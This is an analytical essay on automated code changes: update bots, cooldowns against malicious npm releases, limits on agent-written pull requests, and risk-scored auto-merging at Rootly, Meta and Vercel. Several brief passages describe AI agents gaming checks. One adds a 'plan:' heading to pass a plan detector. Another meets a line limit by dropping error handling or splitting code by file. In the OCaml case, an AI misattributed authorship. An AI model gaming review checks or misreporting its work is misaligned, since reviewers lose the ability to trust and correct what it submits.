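Programmers were receiving many small automated changes years before coding agents arrived. Update bots propose a change when someone publishes a new version of a library, which is outside code that a program uses. Projects that use these bots keep their libraries more up to date. But maintainers, the people who look after a project, often tire of the changes, or merge them without looking at the new library code because the tests pass.

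### A short diff that brings in a lot of code

A project names its libraries in a file called a manifest, and its lock file records the exact versions. The best-known update bots, Renovate and GitHub's Dependabot, compare these files with public registries such as npm, where authors publish JavaScript libraries. If a registry has a newer version, the bot edits the version number, updates the lock file and opens a pull request. The project's tests then run with the new version, and a maintainer merges or closes the pull request.

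Suppose the online shop uses a library that turns receipts into PDF files:

```diff
-    "receipt-pdf": "2.3.4",
+    "receipt-pdf": "2.3.5",
```

The manifest has two changed lines, and the lock file probably has a few more. The shop's diff would look the same whether the library's developers had corrected a spelling mistake or rewritten 5,000 lines between the two versions. By convention, a change in the last part of the version number means the release contains only fixes, and a change in the first part means it may break programs. However, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of Java libraries that found breaking changes in minor releases and in fix releases too.

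The diff may not reveal an attack either. In March 2026, someone used a compromised npm account to publish malicious versions of axios, a popular library for sending web requests. These versions added a second library as a dependency, which installed software for controlling the victim's computer remotely. Someone reviewing the update would have seen a new version number and perhaps some extra lines in a lock file, which many teams exclude from their size limits.

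### Do bots speed up updates?

*Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017) compared 7,470 JavaScript projects on GitHub: 2,578 had received pull requests from Greenkeeper, an early update bot that shut down in 2020, 3,619 displayed a badge that turned red when their libraries were out of date, and 1,273 used neither. Greenkeeper projects upgraded libraries 1.6 times as often as projects with neither tool, and badge projects 1.4 times as often.

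Projects with the badge therefore saw much of the same benefit, with no extra pull requests to review. Maintainers chose whether to use these tools, so neither figure isolates the tools' effect. Greenkeeper projects averaged about twice as many GitHub stars as projects with neither tool, so they may have been better maintained anyway. Greenkeeper projects also reversed upgrades 35% more often, typically after two or three days, which suggests that some updates broke something the tests had missed.

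Later studies of Dependabot found that maintainers merged a much larger share of its pull requests. Alfadel and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests*, studied updates that replace a library version with a known security hole. He, He and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice*, collected 540,665 Dependabot pull requests from 1,823 projects. (This is a different team from the He and colleagues who studied AI use at a software company.)

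| Study | Type of update | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Mirhosseini and Parnin | Greenkeeper, all updates | 32% |
| Alfadel and colleagues | Dependabot, security updates | 65% |
| He, He and colleagues | Dependabot, other updates | 70% |
| He, He and colleagues | Dependabot, security updates | 75% |

The table exaggerates the improvement. He, He and colleagues included only projects that had merged at least ten Dependabot pull requests, which leaves out maintainers who ignored the bot from the start. An unmerged pull request isn't always a rejection, either. In a sample of ten that closed without merging, Dependabot had closed nine because a newer version had come out or someone had already upgraded by hand. Greenkeeper users described library authors who published several versions within minutes to fix their mistakes. A maintainer who merged only the last of five such updates would have the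 library fully up to date despite a merge rate of 20%.

He, He and colleagues also measured how far the dependencies of 613 npm projects lagged behind their latest versions. The average lag fell from 74 days three months before a project adopted Dependabot to 49 days at adoption and 25 days three months later, so these maintainers were already catching up before they adopted the bot. The regression estimates a sudden drop of 31 days at adoption, but some maintainers may have done a round of manual updates at the same time.

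### Why maintainers turn bots down

The median project in that study had received 204 Dependabot pull requests. The package that appeared most often, in 29,352 pull requests, contains type definitions, which programmers use while writing code and customers never run. In the repositories that Tanaka and colleagues studied, Dependabot opened 95,516 pull requests in ten months, an average of 65 for each of 1,462 projects. The typical project received far fewer, so a minority of projects received most of the pull requests.

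Maintainers sometimes receive so many automated requests that they start to ignore them, which Mirhosseini and Parnin call notification fatigue. Not all developers have this problem. In a survey of 131 developers by He, He and colleagues, 31% said Dependabot often opened more pull requests than they could handle, and 47% disagreed. Some respondents said this depended on how many libraries a project uses and how often those libraries release new versions.

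A bot's false alarms can also create noise. Many projects accept any version of a library within a range, such as 2.3.x, so they can start using a new release without a change to the manifest. Greenkeeper reported an issue when such a release appeared to break the tests. Rombaut and colleagues, as cited by He, He and colleagues, found that these reports created a lot of maintenance work and that many were false alarms caused by faults in the project's own test setup. Wessel and colleagues studied many kinds of bots and concluded that noise was the central problem in designing them. As one remedy, they explored a "meta-bot" that stands between the other bots and the maintainers.

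Of the 1,823 projects, 206 (11.3%) had stopped using Dependabot. Only 27 gave reasons, and some gave more than one. Nine complained of notification fatigue, seven of having to handle every library in a separate pull request, and seven of trouble with their package manager, the program that installs libraries. Three said repeated test runs used too much of their computing allowance. But 141 of the 206 switched to another form of automation, 122 of them to Renovate. Most of these maintainers evidently still wanted automatic updates but preferred a tool that gave them more control.

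### Limits on the number of updates

Update bots come with limits on the number of changes they send, which most review guidelines for people lack. GitHub's *Dependabot options reference* gives these defaults:

| Control | Dependabot's default | Effect on the number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on open pull requests | Five, with no cap on security updates | Postpones the rest |
| Schedule | None; the team must choose an interval, from every weekday to once a year | Longer intervals skip more versions |
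| Waiting period after a release | Three days, except for security updates | Skips versions withdrawn in that time |
| Grouping | Off, so each library gets its own pull request | Combines several updates when on |

Renovate allows ten open pull requests at a time and opens at most two an hour, according to *Common practices for Renovate configuration*, a guide from Mend, the company behind the bot. An hourly limit spreads out the interruptions but hardly reduces their number, since two an hour still allows up to 48 a day. Renovate offers a ready-made setting that removes both limits.

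GitHub's *Dependabot pull requests* explains that the cap of five keeps the work manageable, and that Dependabot opens the remaining updates at later scheduled checks as maintainers deal with the first ones. Suppose the shop uses 60 libraries and each has a new version every month. If Dependabot checks once a week and keeps at most five updates open, the shop receives at most about 22 of the 60 updates a month. Each library's next version replaces the one the shop missed, so the backlog doesn't grow indefinitely. The shop's programmers save review time but run older versions of most of their libraries.

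Maintainers adjust these settings as they learn how much they can handle. In He, He and colleagues' data, 56% of Dependabot configurations checked for updates daily and 7% monthly. When maintainers changed the cap more than 90 days after adopting the bot, they lowered it nearly two-thirds of the time.

### Ten updates in one change

Developers in the survey most often asked for updates to be grouped. Of the 84 whose requests He, He and colleagues could classify, 29 wanted this. Dependabot can now group updates, and Renovate can put every update in a single pull request. The web agency OddBird had proposed something similar in *Replace Dependabot With a Single Dependency Upgrade Pull Request* (2022), after finding a dozen pull requests a week unwieldy.

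Suppose ten of the shop's libraries have new versions. Updating them separately takes ten pull requests and at least ten test runs. It may take many more runs, because the updates often edit neighbouring lines of the same lock file. When a merge causes a conflict, Dependabot rebases the remaining updates and their tests run again. If this happens after every merge, the first five updates need 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 runs, and the next five need another 15. Grouping all ten updates in one pull request takes one run if the tests pass.

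If it fails, the result doesn't identify the library responsible. A group is also more likely to fail than any single update. If updates fail independently, the formula for random audits, $1 - (1 - p)^n$, applies here too, with $n = 10$:

| Chance that one update fails | Chance that a group of ten fails |
|---|---|
| 2% | 18% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 24% | 94% |

The last row uses the share of Greenkeeper pull requests that failed their tests in Mirhosseini and Parnin's study. At that rate, grouping ten updates would be nearly useless. If only 2% of updates fail, about four in five groups of ten pass. When a group fails, the shop's programmer can search it by repeatedly halving the group, as Git's bisect command does with commits, and find a single faulty library in three or four more runs. Meanwhile, the other nine updates wait, including any that fix a bug customers have noticed. If the fault appears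 only after the merge, reverting the change undoes all ten updates.

Grouping unrelated libraries also breaks the rule that a change should have a single purpose. But some related libraries work only when their versions match, so they must be updated together to pass the tests. Mend gives an example configuration that combines all minor updates and fixes in one pull request and keeps the riskier major updates separate.

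### Merging without a reviewer

Many maintainers rely on tests to decide whether to merge a bot's update. In He, He and colleagues' survey, 85% agreed that they responded quickly to an update if they could merge it safely, and the median time to merge an ordinary update was about four hours. One developer almost never looked at these pull requests, because "99.99% of PRs are merged automatically" once the tests pass. At the time, GitHub refused to build automatic merging into Dependabot, arguing that it would let malicious versions spread without human supervision. Developers used other tools to merge about 8% of Dependabot's pull requests automatically. Renovate can merge its own updates, but a team has to turn this on, according to Renovate's *Configuration Options*.

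Tests check whether the shop still works, so they may miss a malicious library designed not to break it. In September 2025, an attacker published altered versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes how the new code replaced cryptocurrency addresses in web pages so that payments went to the attacker. npm removed the packages after about two hours, but within minutes an update bot could have proposed them and an automatic rule could have merged them.

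Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited three days before proposing a new version (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). GitHub based the period on a review of 21 widely reported attacks between 2018 and 2026, most of which a waiting period could have stopped. That sample favours attacks that people discovered, so it is weak evidence about those that stayed hidden. GitHub accepts that waiting does little against a backdoor that lies dormant for months. Waiting also works only if somebody examines new versions during those three days, so it depends on registries, automated scanners and security researchers rather than on other projects installing the release first.

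Before the default changed, only 135 of the 1,462 projects that Tanaka and colleagues studied had set a waiting period, most often seven days. About a third of those 135 were responding to a warning from a security checking tool. The study didn't measure whether waiting kept out any malicious code.

Dependabot's compatibility score also pools evidence about ordinary breakages, by giving the percentage of other projects whose tests passed after the same update. Maintainers merged 80% of updates with a perfect score and 30% of those scoring below 80%, so they may have paid attention to it, but only 3.4% of pull requests had a score. He, He and colleagues argue that registries should check new versions for malicious code, since individual maintainers have neither the time nor the expertise. A careful check by npm could replace thousands of cursory checks by maintainers.

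### How far the comparison with coding agents goes

Almost every update in these studies would pass a 200-line limit if the lock file were exempt. Considering the shop's 60 monthly updates for five minutes each would take five hours, and a stricter size limit wouldn't reduce that time. The same applies to coding agents, so a team that wants to limit its review load has to limit the number of changes as well as their size.

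However, the methods that work for update bots may not work for agents. A cap on updates does fairly little harm because the next version of a library usually includes the improvements from any version the team skipped. But if an agent writes 60 features and fixes and the team reviews 22, no later change will contain the other 38. They wait in the queue while the code they build on changes.

Waiting also reveals less about an agent's change than about a library update. Three days after a library's release, scanners have examined it and other projects may have reported faults. Nobody outside the shop will run its new refund code, so the reviewer learns nothing more about it by waiting. Tests are weaker evidence too. The shop's existing tests can check a library update, but a new feature needs new tests, which the agent may have written itself.

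Reading the diff is more useful for an agent's change than for a library update. A reviewer learns almost nothing about the new PDF code from the two changed lines in the manifest, while the diff of an agent's refund feature contains the decisions that the shop has to approve. Combining ten such features into one change would reduce the number of review requests, but not the amount of code a reviewer has to understand.

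## What limits are placed on agent-written changes?

Software projects limit how large an agent-written change may be, how many an author may have open, or who may submit one. Some ban agent-written changes altogether. A common argument for limiting size is that large agent-written changes are less likely to be merged than small ones. None of the studies below shows that large changes contain more defects for their length, or that a size limit helps reviewers find more defects.

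### Larger changes merge less often

Most of the evidence comes from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents wrote on GitHub. It contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, written by OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, for which the dataset also includes reviews and comments. Codex wrote 65% of this subset and Claude Code about 1%.

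In *The Dose Makes the Agent*, Farrag, Destefanis, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) treated the size of a change like the dose of a drug. They examined how size related to the chance of merging and to friction in review, and found a negative relation for every agent.

Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, put figures on the difference. Maintainers merged 71% of the subset, and the pull requests they didn't merge tended to be larger. The study measures the gap with Cliff's delta, which compares every merged change with every unmerged one:

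$$\delta = P(\text{merged is larger}) - P(\text{merged is smaller})$$

For changed lines, δ is −0.17. If you picked one merged and one unmerged change at random, the unmerged one would be larger about 58% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The difference in the number of files is smaller (−0.10), and the difference in failed automatic checks is larger (−0.24).

Differences between agents, rather than change size, may explain part of the gap. Codex had the highest merge rate, at 83%, while Claude Code's was 59%. In a later sample from the same subset, the median change was 65 lines for Codex and 445 for Claude Code. Pooling all the agents therefore partly compares Codex with the rest. Merge rates also differed by task, with maintainers merging 84% of documentation changes but 55% of those meant to improve performance. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software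 Development?* (2026) suggests that developers may give Codex simpler and better-defined work, which would make its changes both shorter and easier to accept.

In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) controlled for which agent wrote a change and whether anyone had reviewed it. Larger changes were still less likely to be merged, so differences between agents don't fully explain the link between size and merging. But their copy of the dataset dates from November 2025, and companies have since replaced the models behind these agents with much stronger ones.

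### Why maintainers turn changes down

Few maintainers give size as their reason. Ehsani and colleagues drew 600 rejected pull requests and could still read 562 of them. The main reasons were:

| Reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No meaningful response from a person | 228 |
| Another pull request did the same work | 142 |
| Failed build or tests | 99 |
| Unwanted feature, or excessive changes | 24 |
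| Incorrect code | 19 |
| Incomplete code | 15 |
| Other | 35 |

The fourth row includes a maintainer who wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". Even if every pull request in that row drew a complaint about size, they would make up only 4% of the total. Size could matter more than this suggests, because a maintainer may look at a 3,000-line change and close the tab without giving a reason, and that change would count in the first row.

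Maintainers seem to object to size mostly when changes are agent-written. The sample in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) includes both agent-written and human-written pull requests, but every one that maintainers rejected for its size was agent-written.

### A merge is not a measure of quality

A project can reject good code, for example because someone else has submitted the same fix, and it can also merge code that nobody has checked. Russo found that 80% of the agent-written pull requests merged without a review or comment were merged within six minutes of opening. Merged pull requests that did receive a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Some of the merges may have been automatic, since the records don't show whether a person or a bot closed a pull request.

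*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that attributes of the submitter explained whether a change merged better than any other group of factors did, for both human-written and agent-written changes. The paper warns that a change gets no independent check when the same person or agent writes and merges it, and suggests requiring approval from someone else.

The lower merge rate of large changes could mean that they are worse, that maintainers find them tiring, or that strangers are more likely than colleagues to send them. Counting reverts wouldn't show which explanation is right either, because projects also undo changes when they redesign something. Nachuma and Zibran left reverts out of their main results for this reason.

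### Predicting which changes will take work

A project might limit large changes, even if their quality is fine, to save reviewers' time. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, tested whether a program could identify the most demanding changes as soon as an agent submits them. They counted the reviews and comments on each pull request and labelled the top fifth "high cost". They then trained a model on features such as the lines added, the types of file, the length of the description and whether it contained a plan.

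They report the model's accuracy as an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen high-cost change above a randomly chosen change that isn't high-cost. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

| Test | All features | Size alone |
|---|---|---|
| Later changes | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Repositories the model had not seen | 0.83 | 0.65 |

Size alone did nearly as well as the full model on later changes, but it was much less useful on unfamiliar repositories. A line limit copied from another project may therefore catch the wrong changes, and a team would do better to look at which of its own past changes took the most work.

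Suppose 20 of the online shop's next 100 agent-written changes will need the most discussion. If the shop flags the 20 that the full model ranks highest, it should catch about 14 of them, based on the study's overall figure of 69%. Picking 20 at random would catch about four. The full model also helped among changes of similar length. Among those of 124 to 324 lines, half of the changes it flagged were ones that needed the most discussion, compared with a third of those flagged by size.

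However, the study counts messages, including those from bots, rather than review time or defects. If a reviewer approves 5,000 lines without comment, the change is labeled as requiring little review effort. A model trained on these labels would learn to fast-track such changes, although they may be the ones that need further review most.

Dao and colleagues recommend flagging agent-written changes that add more than 500 lines, rejecting complex ones that come without a plan, and closing any that are inactive for 14 days. They don't compare 500 with other thresholds. They accept that a size rule could unfairly penalise large refactoring that a project needs, and suggest exceptions for changes linked to an issue.

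### More evidence of testing in larger changes

One measure points the other way. Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, looked at whether agent-written changes came with evidence that someone had checked them. They used the V-Model, a scheme from systems engineering that pairs each kind of design work with the kind of test that verifies it:

- a requirement with evidence that the change meets it
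- the design of the whole system with a test of the whole system
- an interface between parts with a test of the parts together
- the logic inside one part with a unit test, which runs that part alone

A pair is "matched" if the pull request contains both halves. If the shop's agent rewrites the refund calculation and a test for that calculation exists, the fourth pair is matched. The third pair doesn't apply if the agent changes no interface. A language model judged the first three pairs, and a fixed rule determined the fourth.

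Dautovi and Wu applied this to 3,648 agent-written changes from AIDev. The second and last columns of the table below are calculated from their results:

| Changed lines | Share of changes | Matched, of all pairs | Not applicable | Matched, of applicable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 40% | 13.3% | 45.8% | 25% |
| 50–200 | 29% | 27.2% | 24.6% | 36% |
| 200–1,000 | 21% | 34.3% | 19.5% | 43% |
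| 1,000–5,000 | 8% | 38.0% | 18.5% | 47% |
| Over 5,000 | 3% | 32.5% | 24.1% | 43% |

The share of all pairs that are matched is nearly three times as high for changes of 1,000 to 5,000 lines as for the smallest changes. Dautovi and Wu caution that part of this rise occurs because fewer pairs apply to small changes, since a two-line fix usually doesn't affect the system's design or interfaces. Among only the pairs that apply, the share still rises, but by less, from 25% to 47%.

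That doesn't mean the larger changes were better tested, because a larger change has more chances to meet the rule for the fourth pair. One test file in the diff is enough, so a 2,000-line change with one test counts as matched, just as a 20-line change with one test does. An existing test also counts if its file name resembles that of the changed code.

The instrument is also unreliable. Dautovi and Wu had decided in advance that it should agree with human raters at least 80% of the time on each pair, but agreement ranged from 4% to 60%. The two raters barely agreed with each other. When Dautovi and Wu ran the instrument again on the same changes, a quarter of its verdicts on individual pairs changed. Of the changes longer than 5,000 lines, 68% exceeded its input limit, so it couldn't process the whole diff.

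The language model may also have been responding to how the changes were presented. Agent-written changes had more matched pairs than comparable human-written ones. Adjusting for size, linked issues and included tests removed that advantage on the pair decided by the rule, but left an advantage of 7 to 11 percentage points on the pairs judged by the model. If larger changes have fuller descriptions, the same bias could exaggerate the effect of size.

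The result is still a useful warning about splitting work. If a programmer moves the tests into a separate change to get under a line limit, both changes are shorter, but the person reviewing the code has no evidence that it works.

### Two very large submissions

In November 2025, a contributor sent the maintainers of the programming language OCaml a pull request of more than 13,000 lines, written with AI, to improve debugging. They rejected it because they had not agreed on a design, had too few people to review so much code, and were worried about copyright. When they asked why some files listed another developer as the author, the contributor replied that the AI had decided this and he hadn't questioned it.

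A 400-line limit would have split the submission into at least 33 pull requests without addressing any of these objections, while a conversation before the contributor started would have addressed most of them.

In January 2026, Matteo Collina opened a pull request of about 19,000 lines that added a virtual file system to Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser. Collina, a member of the project's technical steering committee, disclosed that he had used Claude Code and said he had reviewed all the changes himself. Other developers responded with a petition against AI-written code in the core of Node.js.

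Collina was an established maintainer who could explain his work, so a rule against unknown contributors would not have blocked his change, and his colleagues would still have had 19,000 lines to review. Restricting who may submit code can protect a project from careless strangers, but it doesn't limit how much code trusted colleagues can now produce.

### The kinds of limit in use

Limits on agent-written changes differ in what they restrict and in how an author can get round them. Several of those below also apply to code that people write themselves:

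| What the limit restricts | Example | What an author can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Lines or files in a change | Automatic blocks on oversized changes | Send the same work in more pieces |
| Open changes per contributor | The cap on waiting patches in Linux's networking code | Put more into each change |
| Changes per day | Meta's daily quotas | Put more into each change, or build up a backlog |
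| Work without prior agreement | Ghostty's rule that AI-written changes must address an accepted issue | Send a huge change for an agreed task |
| The agent's own behaviour | GitHub's instructions for agents that build stacks | Use an agent that ignores them |
| Any use of AI | Gentoo's ban | Use AI without saying so |

Blocks on size are still fairly unusual, since only 18% of respondents in Newman and colleagues' survey had used or seen one.

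In January 2026, Ghostty, a terminal program, adopted a rule for outside contributors: its maintainers close AI-written pull requests that don't refer to an issue they have already accepted. This comes close to requiring a plan before a large change, because the maintainers can reject an idea after reading a paragraph instead of the code.

Requiring a plan in the pull request itself is a weaker limit. Dao and colleagues found that agents were less likely to abandon a change after feedback if they had stated a plan, but their program detected plans by words such as "plan:" or "steps:". An agent could pass that check by adding a heading to its description.

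The council of Gentoo, a version of Linux, voted in April 2024 to ban contributions made with AI tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics. Under a ban, maintainers don't have to judge whether a change is too large, and they can cite the rule when they close a pull request. But a ban also excludes small, correct fixes, and it depends on contributors being honest. Dautovi and Wu note that their rules for identifying agent-written code can't detect AI help inside an editor if it leaves no trace in the repository.

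GitHub lets maintainers temporarily restrict comments, issues and pull requests to people who have contributed before, or to the project's collaborators. Since February 2026, maintainers have also been able to disable pull requests or permanently limit them to collaborators. These settings control who may open a pull request, but they don't limit how many each person may open or how large each may be.

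### Do agents follow instructions about size?

Many projects keep a file of instructions for agents in the repository. The shop could add a line such as "Keep each pull request under 300 changed lines and include its tests". This is easy to try, but there is little evidence that it works.

According to Farrag's summary, these files most often cover testing, coding conventions, implementation details and architecture. Studies of their effects give mixed results. In one experiment he cites, the files barely changed how many benchmark tasks agents completed, but raised the cost. In another study he cites, adding an instruction file raised the share of merged changes in some projects and lowered it in others. Neither result shows whether an agent would keep to a line limit.

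Ehsani and colleagues attribute only nine of 562 rejections mainly to an agent's failure to follow or understand a reviewer's instructions. This is weak evidence that agents follow instructions well, since most of the rejected changes never reached the stage where a reviewer gives instructions, either because nobody responded to them or because they duplicated other work.

An agent could also follow a size rule badly. Told to stay under 300 lines, it might leave out error handling, stop halfway through a feature, or write 900 lines and split them by file. An automatic check outside the agent can at least enforce the limit. A team could test the effect of the size instruction by giving agents the same tasks with and without it, then comparing the total lines, the number of pull requests and the defects in each finished feature.

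### Do caps produce more, smaller changes?

Some authors split their work when a reviewer objects. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* quotes one response to an oversized pull request: "I'll break this down into several smaller ones". Ehsani and colleagues, by contrast, quote a maintainer who closed a pull request because a later one combined all the related changes. Neither case involved a formal cap, and none of these studies compares a project's changes before and after it introduced one.

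A cap on lines per change encourages authors to split their work into more changes, but adding a cap on the number of open changes limits how much code can wait for review. The second cap alone would encourage them to combine changes. Suppose the shop allows 400 lines per change and three open changes per programmer. Each programmer can then have at most 1,200 lines waiting, however fast the agents work. Eight programmers could still have 9,600 lines waiting, which would take 24 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. The shop should therefore base the caps on how many hours its reviewers have.

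The shop must also count all of a programmer's changes together. If each agent had a separate allowance, a programmer could get round the cap by starting another. In Farrag's study, over half of the comments on agent-written changes were on pull requests that a developer had opened under their own account.

Even a strict limit of 200 lines would not affect most agent-written pull requests. In Dautovi and Wu's sample, 31% had 200 lines or more, and 11% had 1,000 or more. A 1,000-line limit could spare reviewers a submission like the OCaml one, but it would not affect nearly nine in ten pull requests.

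## Can risk replace size as the test for human review?

Risk scores can identify many changes that are unlikely to cause an outage, and some companies now merge those changes without a human reviewer. But a score doesn't make the remaining changes easier to read, and most of the companies described here still discourage or restrict large changes.

The case for judging risk instead of size rests on changes like this one. The online shop lets customers look up their own orders, and a programmer wants members to see orders from other people in their household:

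```diff
 def can_view(user, order):
-    return user.id == order.customer_id
+    return user.id == order.customer_id or user.is_member
```

A small change to an access rule could let any member read any customer's name and address. Renaming `delivery_fee` to `shipping_fee` in 1,000 places changes 2,000 lines, but if the programmer misses one place, a test will probably fail. A 400-line limit would block the renaming and allow the change to the access rule.

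### Rootly's case against small changes

Rootly, which sells software for managing outages, limited its programmers to a couple of hundred lines per change for two years. According to Rootly's *Why we got rid of our small-PR rule*, the company dropped the limit after AI began writing most of its code. Agents tended to produce a whole feature at once. When Rootly asked them for stacks instead, in which each small change builds on the one before, review comments on the second change often depended on decisions in the fourth.

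Every change at Rootly now carries a label of low, medium or high risk, based on what would break if it had a fault. Rootly would call 3,000 lines low-risk if a feature flag keeps them switched off, they don't alter the database's structure or anything other teams rely on, and staff will try them first. It would call 12 lines high-risk if they alter the index of a table with 50 million rows. An AI reviewer assesses the risk, and a person then decides how closely to read the change. The author must explain how to undo it.

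The flag may offer less protection than this suggests. Rootly lists several typical AI mistakes, including a flag that covers the normal path through the code but not the error path, so code that is supposed to be off may run anyway. Turning the flag on is also a tiny change that exposes customers to all 3,000 lines. Rootly therefore turns features on gradually, first for its own staff, then for a few customers, then for 10%, and switches them off if something breaks. That should contain a crash, but if a shop's new code miscalculated refunds, the error could reach every customer before anyone complained.

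Rootly gives no figures for outages before and after it dropped the rule. In *Stop trying to review AI's code faster*, Rootly co-founder Rousseau (2026) argues more broadly for detecting faults after release and undoing them automatically, but he admits, "I won't claim it works yet." InfoQ's *Rootly Drops Small PR Rule as Agentic AI Changes Code Review Economics* reports that the backup company Rewind has followed Rootly anyway, building similar risk labels into its AI review tool.

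### How Meta's RADAR chooses changes

Meta's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), goes further than Rootly's labels, because the changes it approves can merge without any human review. Adams and colleagues describe the checks:

1. RADAR sorts changes by their source: a person, a deterministic codemod, an AI-generated codemod, or one of the runbooks (prepared prompts) for Meta's bulk-editing tool, RACER.
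2. It excludes open-source code, code covered by financial reporting law and anything that requires additional reviews. For changes that people write, it also checks the author's role and looks for forbidden files and phrases.
3. A model called the Diff Risk Score estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident, meaning a serious fault in the live product. Only changes below a threshold continue.
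4. A language model reads the code. It must place every edit in a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A single danger sign, such as a logic error or a way round a login, sends the change to a person.
5. The automated tests and other checks must give acceptable results.
6. An approved change from a bot waits for a set time before it merges, and a person can still reject it during the delay.

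The new `can_view` rule should fail the fourth check, provided the language model notices that the shop's members don't all live together.

The threshold depends on the source:

| Source | Risk score must be in the | AI reads each change? |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic codemod | No score needed | No |
| RACER runbook on an approved list | Safest 50% | Yes |
| Other runbooks and AI bots | Safest 20% | Yes |
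| Person | Safest 5% | Yes |

These are defaults, and each organisation within Meta can set its own. One organisation effectively ignores the score for bots' changes and relies on the language model. When a person's change passes, the author can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. RADAR waives the later review if the change meets stricter criteria, which Adams and colleagues don't specify.

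Changes from a deterministic codemod skip both the score and the AI review because someone has already approved the codemod's rule. Each change from an AI-generated codemod has to pass both checks individually.

### Quotas of 10 to 2,000 changes a day

Meta also limits how many changes each runbook can merge in a day. The quotas range from 10 to 2,000, and runbooks with good records get higher ones. To qualify for any quota, a runbook needs 60 days with no incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people and enough merged changes to judge it by. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that edit sensitive code.

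The quotas stop any one runbook from flooding the merge queue. They also limit the damage a faulty runbook can do before someone notices. If a runbook goes wrong on Monday morning and nobody notices until Wednesday night, a quota of 10 changes a day allows at most 30 faulty changes, while a quota of 2,000 allows up to 6,000.

Sixty days without an incident is weak evidence that a runbook is safe. At 10 changes a day, a runbook can merge at most 600 changes in that time. By the rule of three, 600 changes without an incident are consistent, at 95% confidence, with an incident rate of up to 0.5%. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) puts Meta's average at about two incidents per thousand changes, less than half that rate. Showing with the same confidence that a runbook is no worse than average would take about 1,500 changes without an incident.

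### How well does the score predict incidents?

Meta developed the Diff Risk Score to relax its code freezes, which are periods such as the Black Friday weekend when programmers can't merge their work. According to Meta (2025), during one event in 2024 the score allowed programmers to merge more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked.

In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) compare several models for producing the score. The model in use at the time was a regression with about a dozen features, including the number of lines changed relative to the file's size, the number of files, the author's experience and whether the same files had caused incidents before. The best alternative was a language model that takes the change's title, test plan and diff as input. They trained it on past changes, each followed by a 1 if it had caused an incident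 and a 0 if it hadn't. A new change's score is the probability the model gives to a 1 coming next.

They tested the models on 181,052 later changes, of which 305 had caused incidents:

| Changes stopped | Incidents caught by the regression | Incidents caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

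This is much better than chance, but nearly all the warnings are false alarms. Stopping the riskiest 10% would catch 129 incidents but hold up about 18,100 changes, or 140 for every incident caught. The safest half still contains about 35 incidents.

### Testing RADAR's results

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. Its changes had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate.

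RADAR selects the changes least likely to fail, so these figures don't show that it reviews code better than people do. In the test by Abreu and colleagues, the safest half of changes caused about an eighth as many incidents as the riskiest half, even without RADAR. RADAR is often stricter than that, and it adds exclusions and a second filter. Selection could therefore explain most or all of the gap. Meta could test this by taking changes that RADAR would approve and sending a random half to human reviewers. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random.

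The rates are also per change reviewed, and RADAR didn't merge 38% of the changes it reviewed. If all the incidents and reverts came from changes it merged, its revert rate per merged change would be about half that of other changes, and its incident rate about a thirtieth.

The incident rate is probably based on very few incidents. If other changes cause incidents at Meta's average rate, a fiftieth of that rate would mean about 21 incidents in 535,290 changes. Meta's experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. That conclusion is more relevant than the ratio, although it is the company's own judgement in hindsight.

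Adams and colleagues also say that Meta relaxed RADAR's threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50% without making it less safe. RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes afterwards, but they don't give the earlier rate, and they report safety only for the whole period. Readers therefore can't tell from these figures how the looser threshold affected approvals or safety.

Finally, they report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%". This can't be literally true, since a 100% cut would leave no time. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reads it as 3.3 times as fast, a cut of about 70%. If they meant that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, the cut would be about 77%. Either way, they are comparing easy changes with harder ones.

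### A closer comparison at Vercel

Vercel, which hosts websites, provides a fairer comparison because its AI classifier had labelled all the changes low-risk, whether or not a person reviewed them. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that 671 of these changes merged without human review and none were reverted. People reviewed another 513, and two of those were reverted.

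Engineers could still ask for a review, and they may have done so when they were unsure of their code, which would make the reviewed group riskier. The sample is also small enough that, by Vercel's calculation, no reverts in 671 changes is consistent with a revert rate of up to 0.6%. The result makes a large increase in reverts unlikely, but it is weak evidence about faults that nobody noticed.

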